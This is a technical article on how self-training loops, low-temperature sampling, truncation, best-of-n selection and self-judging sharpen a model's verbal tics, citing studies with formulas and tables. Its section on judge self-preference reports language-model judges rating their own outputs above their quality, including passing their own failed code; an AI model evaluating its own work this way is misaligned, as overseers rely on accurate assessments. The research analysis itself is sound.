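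Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* that top-p and low temperature both reduce entropy and keep the options in the same order. Low temperature widens the odds between any two unequally likely options but never reduces an option's probability to zero. Truncation keeps the odds between the remaining options unchanged and raises all their probabilities by the same factor. At a top-p of 0.95, that factor is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so truncation alone raises a 20% phrase to about 21% at most. The options it cuts never appear in the training text, however common they are as a group.

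Samplers usually apply temperature before truncation, according to Aboulalaâ. In that order, Open Character Training's settings (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95) would raise the probability of the phrase with eighty alternatives from 20% to 50% after one round and 91% after two, if the model learned each round's text exactly. Of the eighty alternatives, 73 would remain after the first round and 47 after the second.

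The combination also removes a tic that starts at 10% against one plain wording at 90%. The low temperature raises the plain wording to 96%, which is above the 95% threshold, so truncation cuts the tic. Neither setting alone would do this in a single round. With the same settings, a tic that starts at 89% or more against one alternative appears every time.

### Truncation compared with repeated fitting

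In a self-training loop with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, Sumit and colleagues separated the effect of truncation from the effect of another common choice, training on each answer more than once. In each of five rounds, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions in at most 32 tokens each. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.95, then trained the model on every answer twice. Over the first four rounds, the average entropy per token of its answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), even though the researchers did not lower the temperature.

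Sumit and colleagues then switched off the truncation, the second pass, or both:

| Sampling | Passes over each answer | Entropy kept per round | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 | Two | 0.795 | 3 |
| Exact | Two | 0.856 | 1 |
| Top-p 0.95 | One | 0.944 | 3 |
| Exact | One | 1.003 | 1 |

The model lost about 6% of its entropy per round when truncation was the only departure from the ideal case, and about 14% when repeated fitting was, so repeated fitting mattered more. A single pass over the answers also takes half as many training steps as two passes, so the researchers ran a control that fitted half of the answers twice. The control kept 88.1% of the entropy per round, well below the 94.4% kept with a single pass over all the answers, so fewer steps explain only part of the benefit of a single pass.

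Truncation has a larger effect as the model becomes more certain. If the most likely token has a probability of at least 95%, a top-p of 0.95 removes every other token. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds. Truncated sampling kept 81% of the entropy in the model's own probabilities at first, and 64% by the end. Sharper text made the model more certain, so truncation removed every alternative at more steps. Short answers to trivia questions leave little room for variation, so a letter or diary entry would probably have a smaller share of steps with only one token left.

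Repeated fitting also lowers entropy, but for a different reason. On the first pass, the answers are fresh samples from the model, so the upward and downward pushes on each phrase's probability cancel on average. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards these answers, so they are no longer a fair sample of what it would write, and training on them again makes them even more probable. Since each question has only one answer in the data, the model learns to give that answer. This explanation fits the results of single runs with exact sampling, in which the model kept 0.856 of its entropy per round with one answer per question and 0.919 with four.

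The distinction matters for verbal tics because entropy can fall without favouring the likeliest wording. If an opening has a 10% probability for each of 1,000 prompts, about 100 of the sampled answers will contain it. Repeated fitting could then make the opening nearly certain for those 100 prompts and nearly impossible for the other 900. Entropy would fall sharply, but the opening would still appear in about 10% of the answers overall. Low temperature and truncation, by contrast, change the overall share. Sumit and colleagues measured entropy and did not count particular expressions, so their experiment does not show how much either cause would increase a tic.

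Their conditions also differ from those in Open Character Training, which trains on its self-written transcripts only once and collects a thousand responses to each reflection prompt. That stage therefore lacks the larger cause of sharpening in the trivia experiment. It does sample at a temperature of 0.7, which the trivia experiment did not test.

### What happens if the rounds never end

The formula with 1/*T*^*k* assumes that each round's text replaces the last and that the model learns it perfectly. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, proved a related result under weaker assumptions. In their setting, the data accumulate. A model starts with a dataset from outside, generates an output at some temperature, adds it to the dataset and trains again. (The results also hold if it adds a limited number of outputs at a time.) If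 θ_k lists the share of each possible output in a dataset of *k* items, the shares change according to

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\big(\tau(\theta_k)-\theta_k+\text{noise}\big)$$

where τ(θ_k) gives the shares after the temperature adjustment. The noise comes from random sampling and from the imperfect fit of the model.

The theorem for low temperature has two main conditions. First, the adjustment must be continuous, keep unequal options in strict order, and widen the gap between the largest and smallest share in any group of options with unequal, non-zero shares. Marchi and colleagues show that ordinary temperature sampling meets this condition whenever *T* is below 1. Second, after every round of training, the model's probabilities must be within some small distance δ of the shares in the dataset.

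Under these conditions, the shares of any group of options almost surely end up either almost equal or with at least one close to zero. The second outcome is much more likely when the dataset is large and the shares are clearly unequal. As δ approaches zero, a single output takes over the dataset from almost every starting point. This end state is the same however close *T* is to 1, but the theorem does not apply at exactly *T* = 1. There, if the fitting errors average out to zero, the shares only drift at random, by a finite amount that is smaller when the starting dataset is larger.

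The theorem covers temperature but not top-p. It requires options with different probabilities to stay in strict order, and truncation breaks this condition by setting the probabilities of unequal rare options to zero.

The theorem is also hard to apply to language, because a language model has far too many possible responses for its probabilities to match the dataset on each one. Marchi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest sorting outputs into a smaller number of categories, some of which would then disappear. But temperature acts on individual options, so it can change how the categories rank. Suppose a stock opening has a probability of 30% and seventy others have 1% each. Grouped into one category, the other openings have 70% and rank first. After one round of sampling at temperature 0.7, the stock opening has 65% and ranks first instead. The first condition can therefore fail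 for categories even though it holds for the individual openings.

The theorem also leaves open how long the process takes, and accumulating data slows it considerably. In the 60/40 example, suppose each round adds a new dataset as large as the original, sampled at temperature 0.7, and the model matches the accumulated shares exactly. The likelier opening then reaches 65% after three rounds and 71% after ten. It reached 77% after three rounds when each round replaced the data.

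Enough outside data in every round can keep the likeliest wording from taking over completely. Marchi and colleagues show that a small proportion only adds to the error term and doesn't change the main result. In the two-option example, if each round replaces the previous text and half of the new text comes from outside with the original 60/40 split, the likelier opening settles at about 66%. If only a tenth comes from outside, it settles at about 94%.

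## How picking the best of several answers multiplies a favoured expression

Low temperature removes a tic that appears in 5% of replies if the other 95% all use the same plain wording. But if a developer samples several complete replies and keeps the one that a judge scores highest, the same tic can appear in nearly every reply after three rounds. This can happen because a judge may favour a wording for any reason, however rare it is, while low temperature only favours wordings that are already probable.

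Best-of-*n* sampling means drawing *n* answers and keeping the one a judge rates best. The judge can be a person, a reward model or another language model. The developers of Llama 2 used answers selected this way as training text, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

### What one round of selection does

Suppose that the judge never gives two answers the same score. Each answer then has a quantile *u*, the proportion of the model's answers to that prompt that score no higher. An answer at *u* = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of them. The best of *n* drafts lies at or below *u* only if all *n* drafts do, which has probability *u*^*n*. Before selection, the answers are spread evenly over the quantiles, so the derivative of *u*^*n* is the factor by which selection over-represents an answer at *u*:

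$$w(u)=\frac{d}{du}\,u^n=n\,u^{n-1}$$

Keeping the best of four drafts makes the very best answers four times as common in the kept text. Answers at the 50th percentile become half as common, and those at the 25th become one sixteenth as common. Answers above the 63rd percentile become more common.

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) compare this formula with the factor exp(*r*/β) from preference training. Both favour high-scoring answers, but best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score has no effect. It also can't multiply any answer's probability by more than *n* in one round.

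The factor for an expression is the average of *n*·*u*^(*n*−1) over the answers that contain it. If the expression is unrelated to the score, the factor is exactly 1, and the expression's share stays the same on average. If the answers that contain it are spread evenly over the top half of the scores, the factor at *n* = 4 is 1.875, so an expression that appears in 10% of all answers would appear in about 19% of the selected ones. An expression can become more common even if the judge ignores it, as long as it appears more often in answers that score well for other reasons, as a caring opening might in answers that are caring throughout.

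### Win rate and distance from the original

The win rate, one of two numbers commonly used to summarise the effect of selection, is the chance that a selected answer scores higher than a fresh, unselected one. If the selected answer is the best of *n*, and one fresh answer is drawn for comparison, each of the *n* + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest. The selected answer therefore wins with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 80% with four answers to choose from and 94% with sixteen.

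The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution from the original. It is the average, over the kept answers, of the logarithm of the factor above. The average of log *u* among kept answers is −1/*n*, so

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log n+(n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With four drafts this comes to 0.64 nats, so selection makes a typical kept answer about 1.9 times as probable as before.

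Both formulas treat the scores as continuous, but a language model chooses from a discrete set of texts and can write the same one twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that for discrete text the two formulas are upper bounds. If a model has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with *n*. The formula also gave far too high a value for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with about 20 drafts, because the model had so few likely replies. The error is tiny for long answers. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula overstates the divergence at *n* = 4 by at most 0.000024 nats.

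Gui and colleagues showed that best-of-*n* comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate possible at its level of divergence. But an expression can become much more common even when the divergence is small. If the judge looks only for a tic and selection raises it from 5% to 19% of answers, the divergence is just 0.12 nats. Gui and colleagues also found that measured divergence can correspond poorly to features that readers notice, such as response length.

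### A judge that always prefers the tic

Suppose that the judge always prefers an answer with the tic to one without it, and chooses at random otherwise. A kept answer then lacks the tic only if all *n* drafts lack it. For a tic that appears in a proportion *p* of drafts, its share of the kept answers is

$$p_{\text{new}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 4, this is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. If the model learns that share exactly and the developer repeats the procedure, the tic appears in 56% of kept answers after the second round and 96% after the third:

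| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| Best of 4 | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| Best of 2 | 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| Temperature 0.7, no selection, one plain alternative | 5% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

While a tic is rare, each round of picking the best of *n* drafts multiplies its share by almost *n*. Low temperature makes the same tic rarer, because the plain wording is 19 times as likely. That lead matters much less under selection, because one draft in four containing the tic is enough for it to be picked.

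Each round raises the share of answers without the tic to the power *n*, so *k* rounds of best-of-*n* have the same effect as one round of best-of-*n*^*k*. Three rounds with four drafts each are equivalent to picking the best of 64. Picking from four drafts may therefore seem like mild selection to a developer but become very strong selection after a few rounds.

### A slight preference, repeated

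Real judges are rarely so single-minded. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a noisier choice, modelled on services such as Midjourney that show a user four images and let the user pick one. If the *K* candidates have scores *r*(*x*₁) to *r*(*x*_K), the chance of keeping candidate *k* is

$$P(\text{keep }x_k)=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

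This is a soft version of best-of-*n*, in which any candidate can be kept but the best is the most likely to be. Dividing all the scores by a small number before applying the rule makes the choice less random, and in the limit as that number approaches zero, the rule always keeps the best.

Suppose an answer gets a bonus of 0.3 if it contains the tic. Between two otherwise equally good answers, the one with the tic wins 57% of the time, a preference that would be hard to notice by reading a few dozen decisions. When the pool of candidates is very large, the rule multiplies each answer's probability by e^*r* and rescales, so the odds of the tic grow by a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35, in each round.

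The tic's frequency rises from 5% to 19% after five rounds, 51% after ten and 83% after fifteen. It rises more slowly with small pools. If the candidates don't otherwise differ, it reaches 32% after ten rounds with four candidates at a time, and 18% with two.

If the judge always keeps the highest-scoring draft, the effect of the bonus depends on how much the drafts' scores vary before it is added. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One round of best-of-4 then makes a rare tic with a bonus of 0.3 about 1.33 times as common. With a standard deviation of 3, the tic becomes only 1.11 times as common. So a small bias towards a phrase matters most when the drafts are otherwise about equally good, which may well be usual when one model answers the same prompt four times in the same character.

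### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^*r*, the exponentiated reward, rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here *r*\* is the highest score that the original model's outputs can reach. The reason is easiest to see with a very large pool, where each answer's new probability is its old one times e^*r*, divided by the old average of e^*r*. The new average of e^*r* is then the old average of e^(2*r*) divided by the old average of e^*r*. This equals the old average of e^*r* plus the old variance of e^*r* divided by that average.

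So selection works only while the answers still differ in score. For the tic with a bonus of 0.3, the variance in score is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is small at 5% and largest at 50%, so the tic spreads slowly at first and then much faster. A developer who checks the data after two or three rounds would see only a small increase.

The process stops when every remaining answer has the same score. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the original model gives some probability to outputs with the highest score, the distribution converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. Selection can't introduce anything the model would never have written, and it doesn't change the proportions among the top-scoring outputs. If the judge rewards only the tic, every answer ends up with the tic, but the answers otherwise vary as much as the original answers that contained it.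 A general measure of variety could therefore stay high throughout.

With a very large pool, the distribution after *t* rounds is proportional to the original probability times e^(*t*·*r*). Reward training with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/*t* ends at the same distribution, so ten rounds of keeping preferred answers and fine-tuning on them correspond to one run with β = 0.1. A developer chooses β in reward training, but in the loop the equivalent β shrinks with each round without anyone choosing it, so the model can drift further from the original.

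These results assume that the model reproduces the selected distribution exactly. Gui and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-*n* answers improved a model only marginally, because the method uses data inefficiently. They did much better with a loss that used both the best and the worst answer. The percentages above are therefore closer to an upper limit for ordinary fine-tuning, and a pipeline that also trains on rejected answers may come nearer to them.

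The reward must also stay the same from round to round. A score that depends on the model's own probabilities breaks this condition, because it changes whenever the model does. The convergence result holds for any pool of two or more answers, but the equivalence with reward training needs a very large pool.

Outside data limits this growth, as it did for low temperature. If a fifth of each round's text consists of answers selected from pools of four and the rest comes from the original distribution, a bound by Ferbach and colleagues implies that no expression can exceed four times its original share. The 5% tic settles at about 12%, even with the judge that always prefers it. If half of the text consists of selected answers, the bound no longer applies, and the tic settles at about 49% with the same judge.

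### The experiment with images

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. They first trained an image generator on the 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, the noisy choice rule kept 2,500 of them, and the researchers retrained the generator on those. A separate classifier, which correctly classifies 92.39% of test images, provided the scores.

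In one experiment, an image's score was five times a classifier's probability that it showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the average score rose steadily and the output collapsed to airplanes, as the theory predicts.

In another experiment, which is more relevant to character data, the score was proportional to the classifier's confidence in its top class. The rule didn't single out any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became more and more unequal. In the same way, a judge that scores only how well an answer fits a character could spread a particular phrase, if answers with that phrase are easier to recognise as in character.

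Precision, a measure of how realistic single images are, went up, so a developer who inspected the selected images one at a time would have seen an improvement. But the overall distance from the real photographs also increased, mostly because the class shares had become unequal. When two thirds of each round's data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off. Most of the published curves show a single run, though three repeats of the confidence experiment gave similar results.

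### Judges that disagree

All of this assumes one judge with one set of preferences. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) replied in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that the collapse isn't inevitable, even without outside data. In their version, the developer has two reward functions and, for each selection, uses the first with probability *q* and the second otherwise. Under certain conditions, the model settles on a mixture of the outputs that each reward favours.

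The conditions are demanding. The outputs that score near the top on one reward must not overlap with those that score near the top on the other, and the original model must produce both kinds. Outputs outside these two groups must lose probability in every round. Each group must also score clearly lower on the other group's reward. In the simplest case, where this gap is Δ for both groups and the pool is very large, define κ = e^(−Δ). If *q* lies between κ and 1 − κ, the long-run share *a* of the first group satisfies

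$$\frac{q-\kappa}{1-\kappa}\;\le\;a\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-\kappa}$$

With a gap of 3 and equal turns, each group ends up with 47% to 53%. With a gap of 0.3, the size of the bonus in the earlier example, κ is 0.74 and no value of *q* satisfies the condition.

That doesn't make collapse certain, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the two groups are the only outputs, the size of a very small first group is multiplied in each round by *q*/κ + (1 − *q*)κ. At a gap of 0.3, both groups survive if *q* is between 43% and 57%. Outside that range, the group favoured by the more frequently used reward takes over completely.

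Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with rewards for different classes. After 25 rounds with a single reward, the entropy of the class shares was 0.03 nats, compared with a maximum of 2.30 for ten equal classes. It was 1.10 with two rewards used equally often and 1.69 with five. But when two rewards were used 30% and 70% of the time, entropy fell to 0.04, almost as low as with a single reward. For well-separated rewards, the theory predicts a 30/70 split between classes, which has an entropy of 0.61, so the uneven mix preserved much less diversity than predicted.

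In a further experiment, on text, a small Qwen model wrote 500 continuations in each of 30 rounds. One model scored them for helpfulness and another for safety. When both scores were used equally, about 60% of the two-word sequences in the output were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% when only one score was used.

Judges of a single character probably don't conflict enough for this protection to work against tics. A developer could give each statement in a constitution its own judge, such as one for warmth and one for candour. Warmth and candour conflict in some replies, but the character is supposed to have both, and many answers will do fairly well on both. These compromises violate the condition that all answers outside the two favoured groups must become less common. With a gap of 3 and equal turns, an answer that scores less than 0.64 below the top on each reward gains at the expense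 of both groups, and in the simplest model it eventually replaces them. In Falahati and colleagues' tests with simple two-dimensional data, the output collapsed to a compromise when the two favoured points were close together.

Alternating judges also does not protect against a phrase that they all reward. If the warmth judge and the candour judge both give a bonus of 0.3 to "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing", its odds are multiplied by about 1.35 each round, whichever judge is used. Another image experiment by Falahati and colleagues fits this reasoning. It used three learned models of image quality as judges, and when two of them took turns, the variation in the third one's scores collapsed about as far as it did under a single judge. Selection preserved variety only in the qualities that the active judges scored. None of their experiments used judges of personality.

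A lasting mixture doesn't keep a phrase at its original frequency either. Suppose one judge gives the tic a bonus of 0.3, a second subtracts 0.3 for it, and they take equal turns. The tic rises from 5% to about 5.2% in the first round and, if the rounds continue, drifts towards 50%, because the long-run shares depend on how often each judge chooses, not on the tic's starting frequency. Adding the two scores before choosing would cancel the bonus and leave the tic at 5%.

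## How a model's preference for its own phrasing biases the filter

In Anthropic's account, Claude ranked its own responses. When a model judges its own writing in this way, its preferences may depend on how it writes. Those preferences can also change each time developers retrain the model, so the reward isn't fixed from round to round.

Self-preference is a model's tendency, as a judge, to rate its own output above what its quality warrants. A high score for its own answer isn't enough to show this, because the answer may really be better. Self-recognition is the ability to tell one's own text from text by others, which a model could have without favouring either. A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, simply because it rates familiar text highly. Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which for a text *x* of *L* tokens is

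$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log p(x)\right)$$

A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, but so does anyone else's text in a similar style.

### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that models favour their own text because they recognise it. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by a person or another model, and asked it to pick either the better one or the one it had written. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the order changed and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

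In these comparisons, all three models favoured their own summaries. If two models agreed about quality and judged only that, the scores each gave its own summaries against the other's would add up to one. They added up to more, which is evidence of the preference that doesn't depend on human ratings. GPT-4 also told its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy.

To test the link between self-recognition and self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90% after training on 500 articles, and self-preference increased roughly linearly with recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped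 the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that models favor familiar text regardless of whether they wrote it. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared replies from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models. Three weaker models had negative differences, meaning that they undervalued their own replies.

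Part of that 0.52 may come from correct judgments, because people preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. If 5% of all votes were mistakes, more than a third of the votes against GPT-4 would be wrong, and a perfect judge would score about 0.36 on the same measure.

To test whether familiarity explains the bias, Wataoka and colleagues compared each judge's choices with the difference in perplexity between the two replies. Four of the six open models favoured the more familiar, lower-perplexity reply more strongly than people did. When the perplexity difference was the same, most models favoured their own replies no more than other models' replies. One of the four, oasst-pythia-12b, is a partial exception because it favoured familiar replies but undervalued its own. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they couldn't test the explanation on the model with the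 largest bias.

In one of their examples, someone asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began its reply with the stock phrase "As a language model AI, I can't see the physical objects around you", while GPT-3.5 began with the list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own. A single example can't show that the opening caused this choice. Lambert recalls that developers once deleted such phrases by hand, but a GPT-4 filter would have kept this one.

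### Telling bias from better answers

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with those of a panel of three other models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, less than the 54.5% the panel gave it, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' verdicts without the panel would have suggested self-preference. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

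By this measure, bias was much larger in small models. It was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. However, much of the smaller model's score may reflect poor judging ability. A judge that chose at random would declare itself the winner half the time against a far stronger opponent, and the measure would count most of those wins as bias.

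Programming tests don't need a panel, because a program can check whether code works. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often twelve models, judging answers against individual criteria, wrongly passed answers that had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, about 20 times the 1.9% rate for unrelated models' code.

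A strong model's mistakes may be subtler and so harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how hard all twelve judges found them, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where it was zero. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was objectively worse and found that judges still tended to favour it.

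The bias varies by model and task. Pombal and colleagues measured it on medical conversations, using a majority of five judges as the standard. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5, 0.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick. On code, Claude Sonnet's ratio was 1.78. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's bias on code or medical advice carries over to its own character data.

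### How well familiarity explains the bias

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the bias should disappear among equally familiar texts. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open models as judges, using only the quarter of texts that each judge found most familiar. The ratio was 1.48 for code and 1.03 for medical conversations, both still above 1 after allowing for sampling error. It was 0.94 for a set of instruction-following tasks, which shows no bias. However, familiarity can still vary widely within that quarter, and a judge's own texts may be the most familiar ones in it.

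Recognition separated the cases better. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified code as its own and 0.72 when it failed to. For medical conversations, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. For instruction-following tasks, they were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to distinguish. These results do not prove that recognition causes the bias, since some texts may be both easier to recognise and harder to judge.

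In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether familiarity could explain why judges often choose an English answer over one in another language. Judges' preferences correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so familiarity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. This is weak evidence about phrasing, though, because Zhou and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the judge's usual style and measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. These steps removed most of the stylistic difference that might lead a judge to favour its own phrasing.

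Chen and colleagues did the reverse and changed the style while keeping the content. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and the 70-billion-parameter version's from 3.3 to 1.4. Wording seems to matter a good deal, but rewriting makes text both less familiar and harder to recognise, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

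Chen and colleagues also found that training two models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. Perhaps each model's text became more familiar to the other. If so, models trained on the same character data might overlook the same verbal tics.

### Self-filtering as a temperature

Most of these experiments compare a model's text with someone else's, but in self-filtering the model usually wrote every draft. If the judge gives each draft the same bonus for being its own, the ranking doesn't change. Familiarity can still affect the ranking because some drafts are more typical of the model than others.

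Suppose the judge's score includes *b*·log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for the whole response and *b* is the strength of its preference for familiar text. Under the noisy choice rule of Ferbach and colleagues, selection from a very large pool multiplies each response's probability by e raised to its score. If the drafts are equally good otherwise,

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,e^{\,b\log p(x)}=p(x)^{1+b}$$

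This is the same as sampling whole responses at a temperature of *T* = 1/(1 + *b*), so a preference of *b* = 0.43 is equivalent to a temperature of 0.7. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang et al., 2024) analyses self-improvement more generally as "sharpening", in which a model acts as its own verifier and training concentrates its probability on responses that it rates highly, without adding outside information.

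Self-filtering and low temperature reinforce each other when a reply depends on a single choice. In the earlier example of two openings at 60% and 40%, sampling at temperature 0.7 raises the more likely one to 64%, and adding a filter with *b* = 0.43 raises it to 68%.

Low-temperature sampling and the filter can also oppose each other, because the filter compares complete responses rather than single tokens. When a stock opening with a 20% share competes with eighty alternatives that all begin with "I", sampling at a temperature of 0.7 lowers its share to 12%. The filter alone would raise it to 47%, because no single alternative is as familiar as the stock opening. Using both gives 33%, so the filter more than reverses the effect of the temperature. These figures assume that the rest of the reply varies equally after every opening. Self-filtering therefore favors a fixed phrase over an idea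 that the model words differently each time.

### Why an updated judge compounds the effect

If developers train the model on the filtered text and then use the new model as both writer and judge, familiar wording gains twice. It is more common in the next drafts, and the judge also finds it more familiar. If the original model stays on as the judge, only the drafts change. After *k* rounds, with perfect learning, the two arrangements give

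$$p_k(x)\propto p_0(x)^{(1+b)^k}\quad\text{(updated judge)},\qquad p_k(x)\propto p_0(x)^{1+kb}\quad\text{(original judge)}$$

At *b* = 0.3, the exponent after ten rounds is 13.8 with the updated judge and 4 with the original one. An opening that starts at 60% against one alternative therefore reaches 99.6% with the updated judge and 84% with the original. After three rounds the difference is small, at 71% and 68%. Keeping an old judge slows the growth, but the model still converges on the highest-scoring outputs under a fixed reward.

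If most replies use one plain wording, a preference for familiar phrasing on its own makes a rare tic rarer, as low temperature does. If the judge also gives the tic a fixed bonus *c*, the tic becomes more common only when its odds are already above e^(−*c*/*b*). With a bonus of 0.3, the tic must already appear in more than 27% of replies when *b* = 0.3, but in only about 5% when *b* = 0.1.

This account is idealised, since developers prompt judges for an opinion rather than calculating scores from their probabilities. Including the full log *p*(*x*) in the score would also penalise long answers heavily, because nearly every extra token lowers it. But Wataoka and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges tend to favour longer answers.

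Perplexity avoids that penalty by averaging over length, but the averaging makes any one phrase matter much less. Suppose the score includes 5 times the average log probability per token. In a 500-token letter, the exponent is 1 + 5/500, or 1.01, so the odds of a phrase that is 20 times as likely as an alternative increase by only 3% per round. In a 20-token reply, the exponent is 1.25 and the odds roughly double.

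The formula also depends on the noisy choice rule. If a developer always keeps the highest-scoring of four drafts and the drafts differ only in familiarity, even a tiny preference determines every choice, and the opening's share rises from 60% to 97% in one round.

### What graded recognition would do instead

Recognition could affect a filter differently if some drafts seem more like the model's own than others. An ideal detector would compare *p*(*x*) with the text's probability among other writers, *m*(*x*). If the judge's score includes *b*·log(*p*(*x*)/*m*(*x*)), selection gives

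$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)^{1+b}}{m(x)^b}$$

Such a judge rewards distinctive wording, even if the model uses it rarely. Suppose a tic appears in 5% of the model's replies but only 0.1% of other writers' replies. Plain wording is more familiar, but the tic is better evidence of who wrote the reply. These are the shares at *b* = 0.3, with an updated judge, perfect learning and no change in how others write:

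| What the judge rewards | Wording and its alternatives | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own authorship, equally in every draft | Tic against one plain wording | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Familiarity | Tic against one plain wording | 5% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Familiarity | Likelier of two openings | 60% | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Familiarity | Stock opening against eighty at 1% each | 20% | 38% | 66% | 90% |
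| Distinctiveness | Tic against one plain wording | 5% | 15% | 45% | 86% |

So the two explanations can predict opposite outcomes for the same tic. The results of Pombal and colleagues fit the recognition explanation somewhat better, but they come from code, medical conversations and instruction-following tasks. It is also easier for a model to recognise its own text among other models' answers than to rank its own drafts by how typical they are. Panickssery and colleagues found that even telling authors apart was much harder when a model saw one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 did this with useful accuracy, and it rarely identified any summary as its own, including those it had written.

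An equal bonus for all of the model's drafts is harmless when the filter judges only those drafts, but not when it also judges text from outside the loop. Suppose half of the candidates come from people or unrelated models and are just as good as the model's own. Under the noisy choice rule with a large pool, a bonus of 1 for the model's own text would cut the outside share of the selected text from 50% to 27%. The filter would thus remove some of the outside text that slows the growth of favoured phrases.

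### Whether filtering by confidence prevents collapse

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that a model can prevent collapse by filtering its own output according to its internal confidence, even when all the training data are synthetic. This seems to contradict the temperature argument. In their analysis, errors grow exponentially without such filtering unless there is enough real data.

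In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that selection can cause collapse even when developers keep all the earlier data. They represent the data as a bell curve in one or more dimensions. In each round, the filter adds a fixed share of the new samples to the pool, choosing those closest to a target. The pool's average moves to the target, and the pool's variance shrinks to zero, roughly as a power of the number of rounds. Without selection, accumulating data would have prevented the variance from shrinking to zero.

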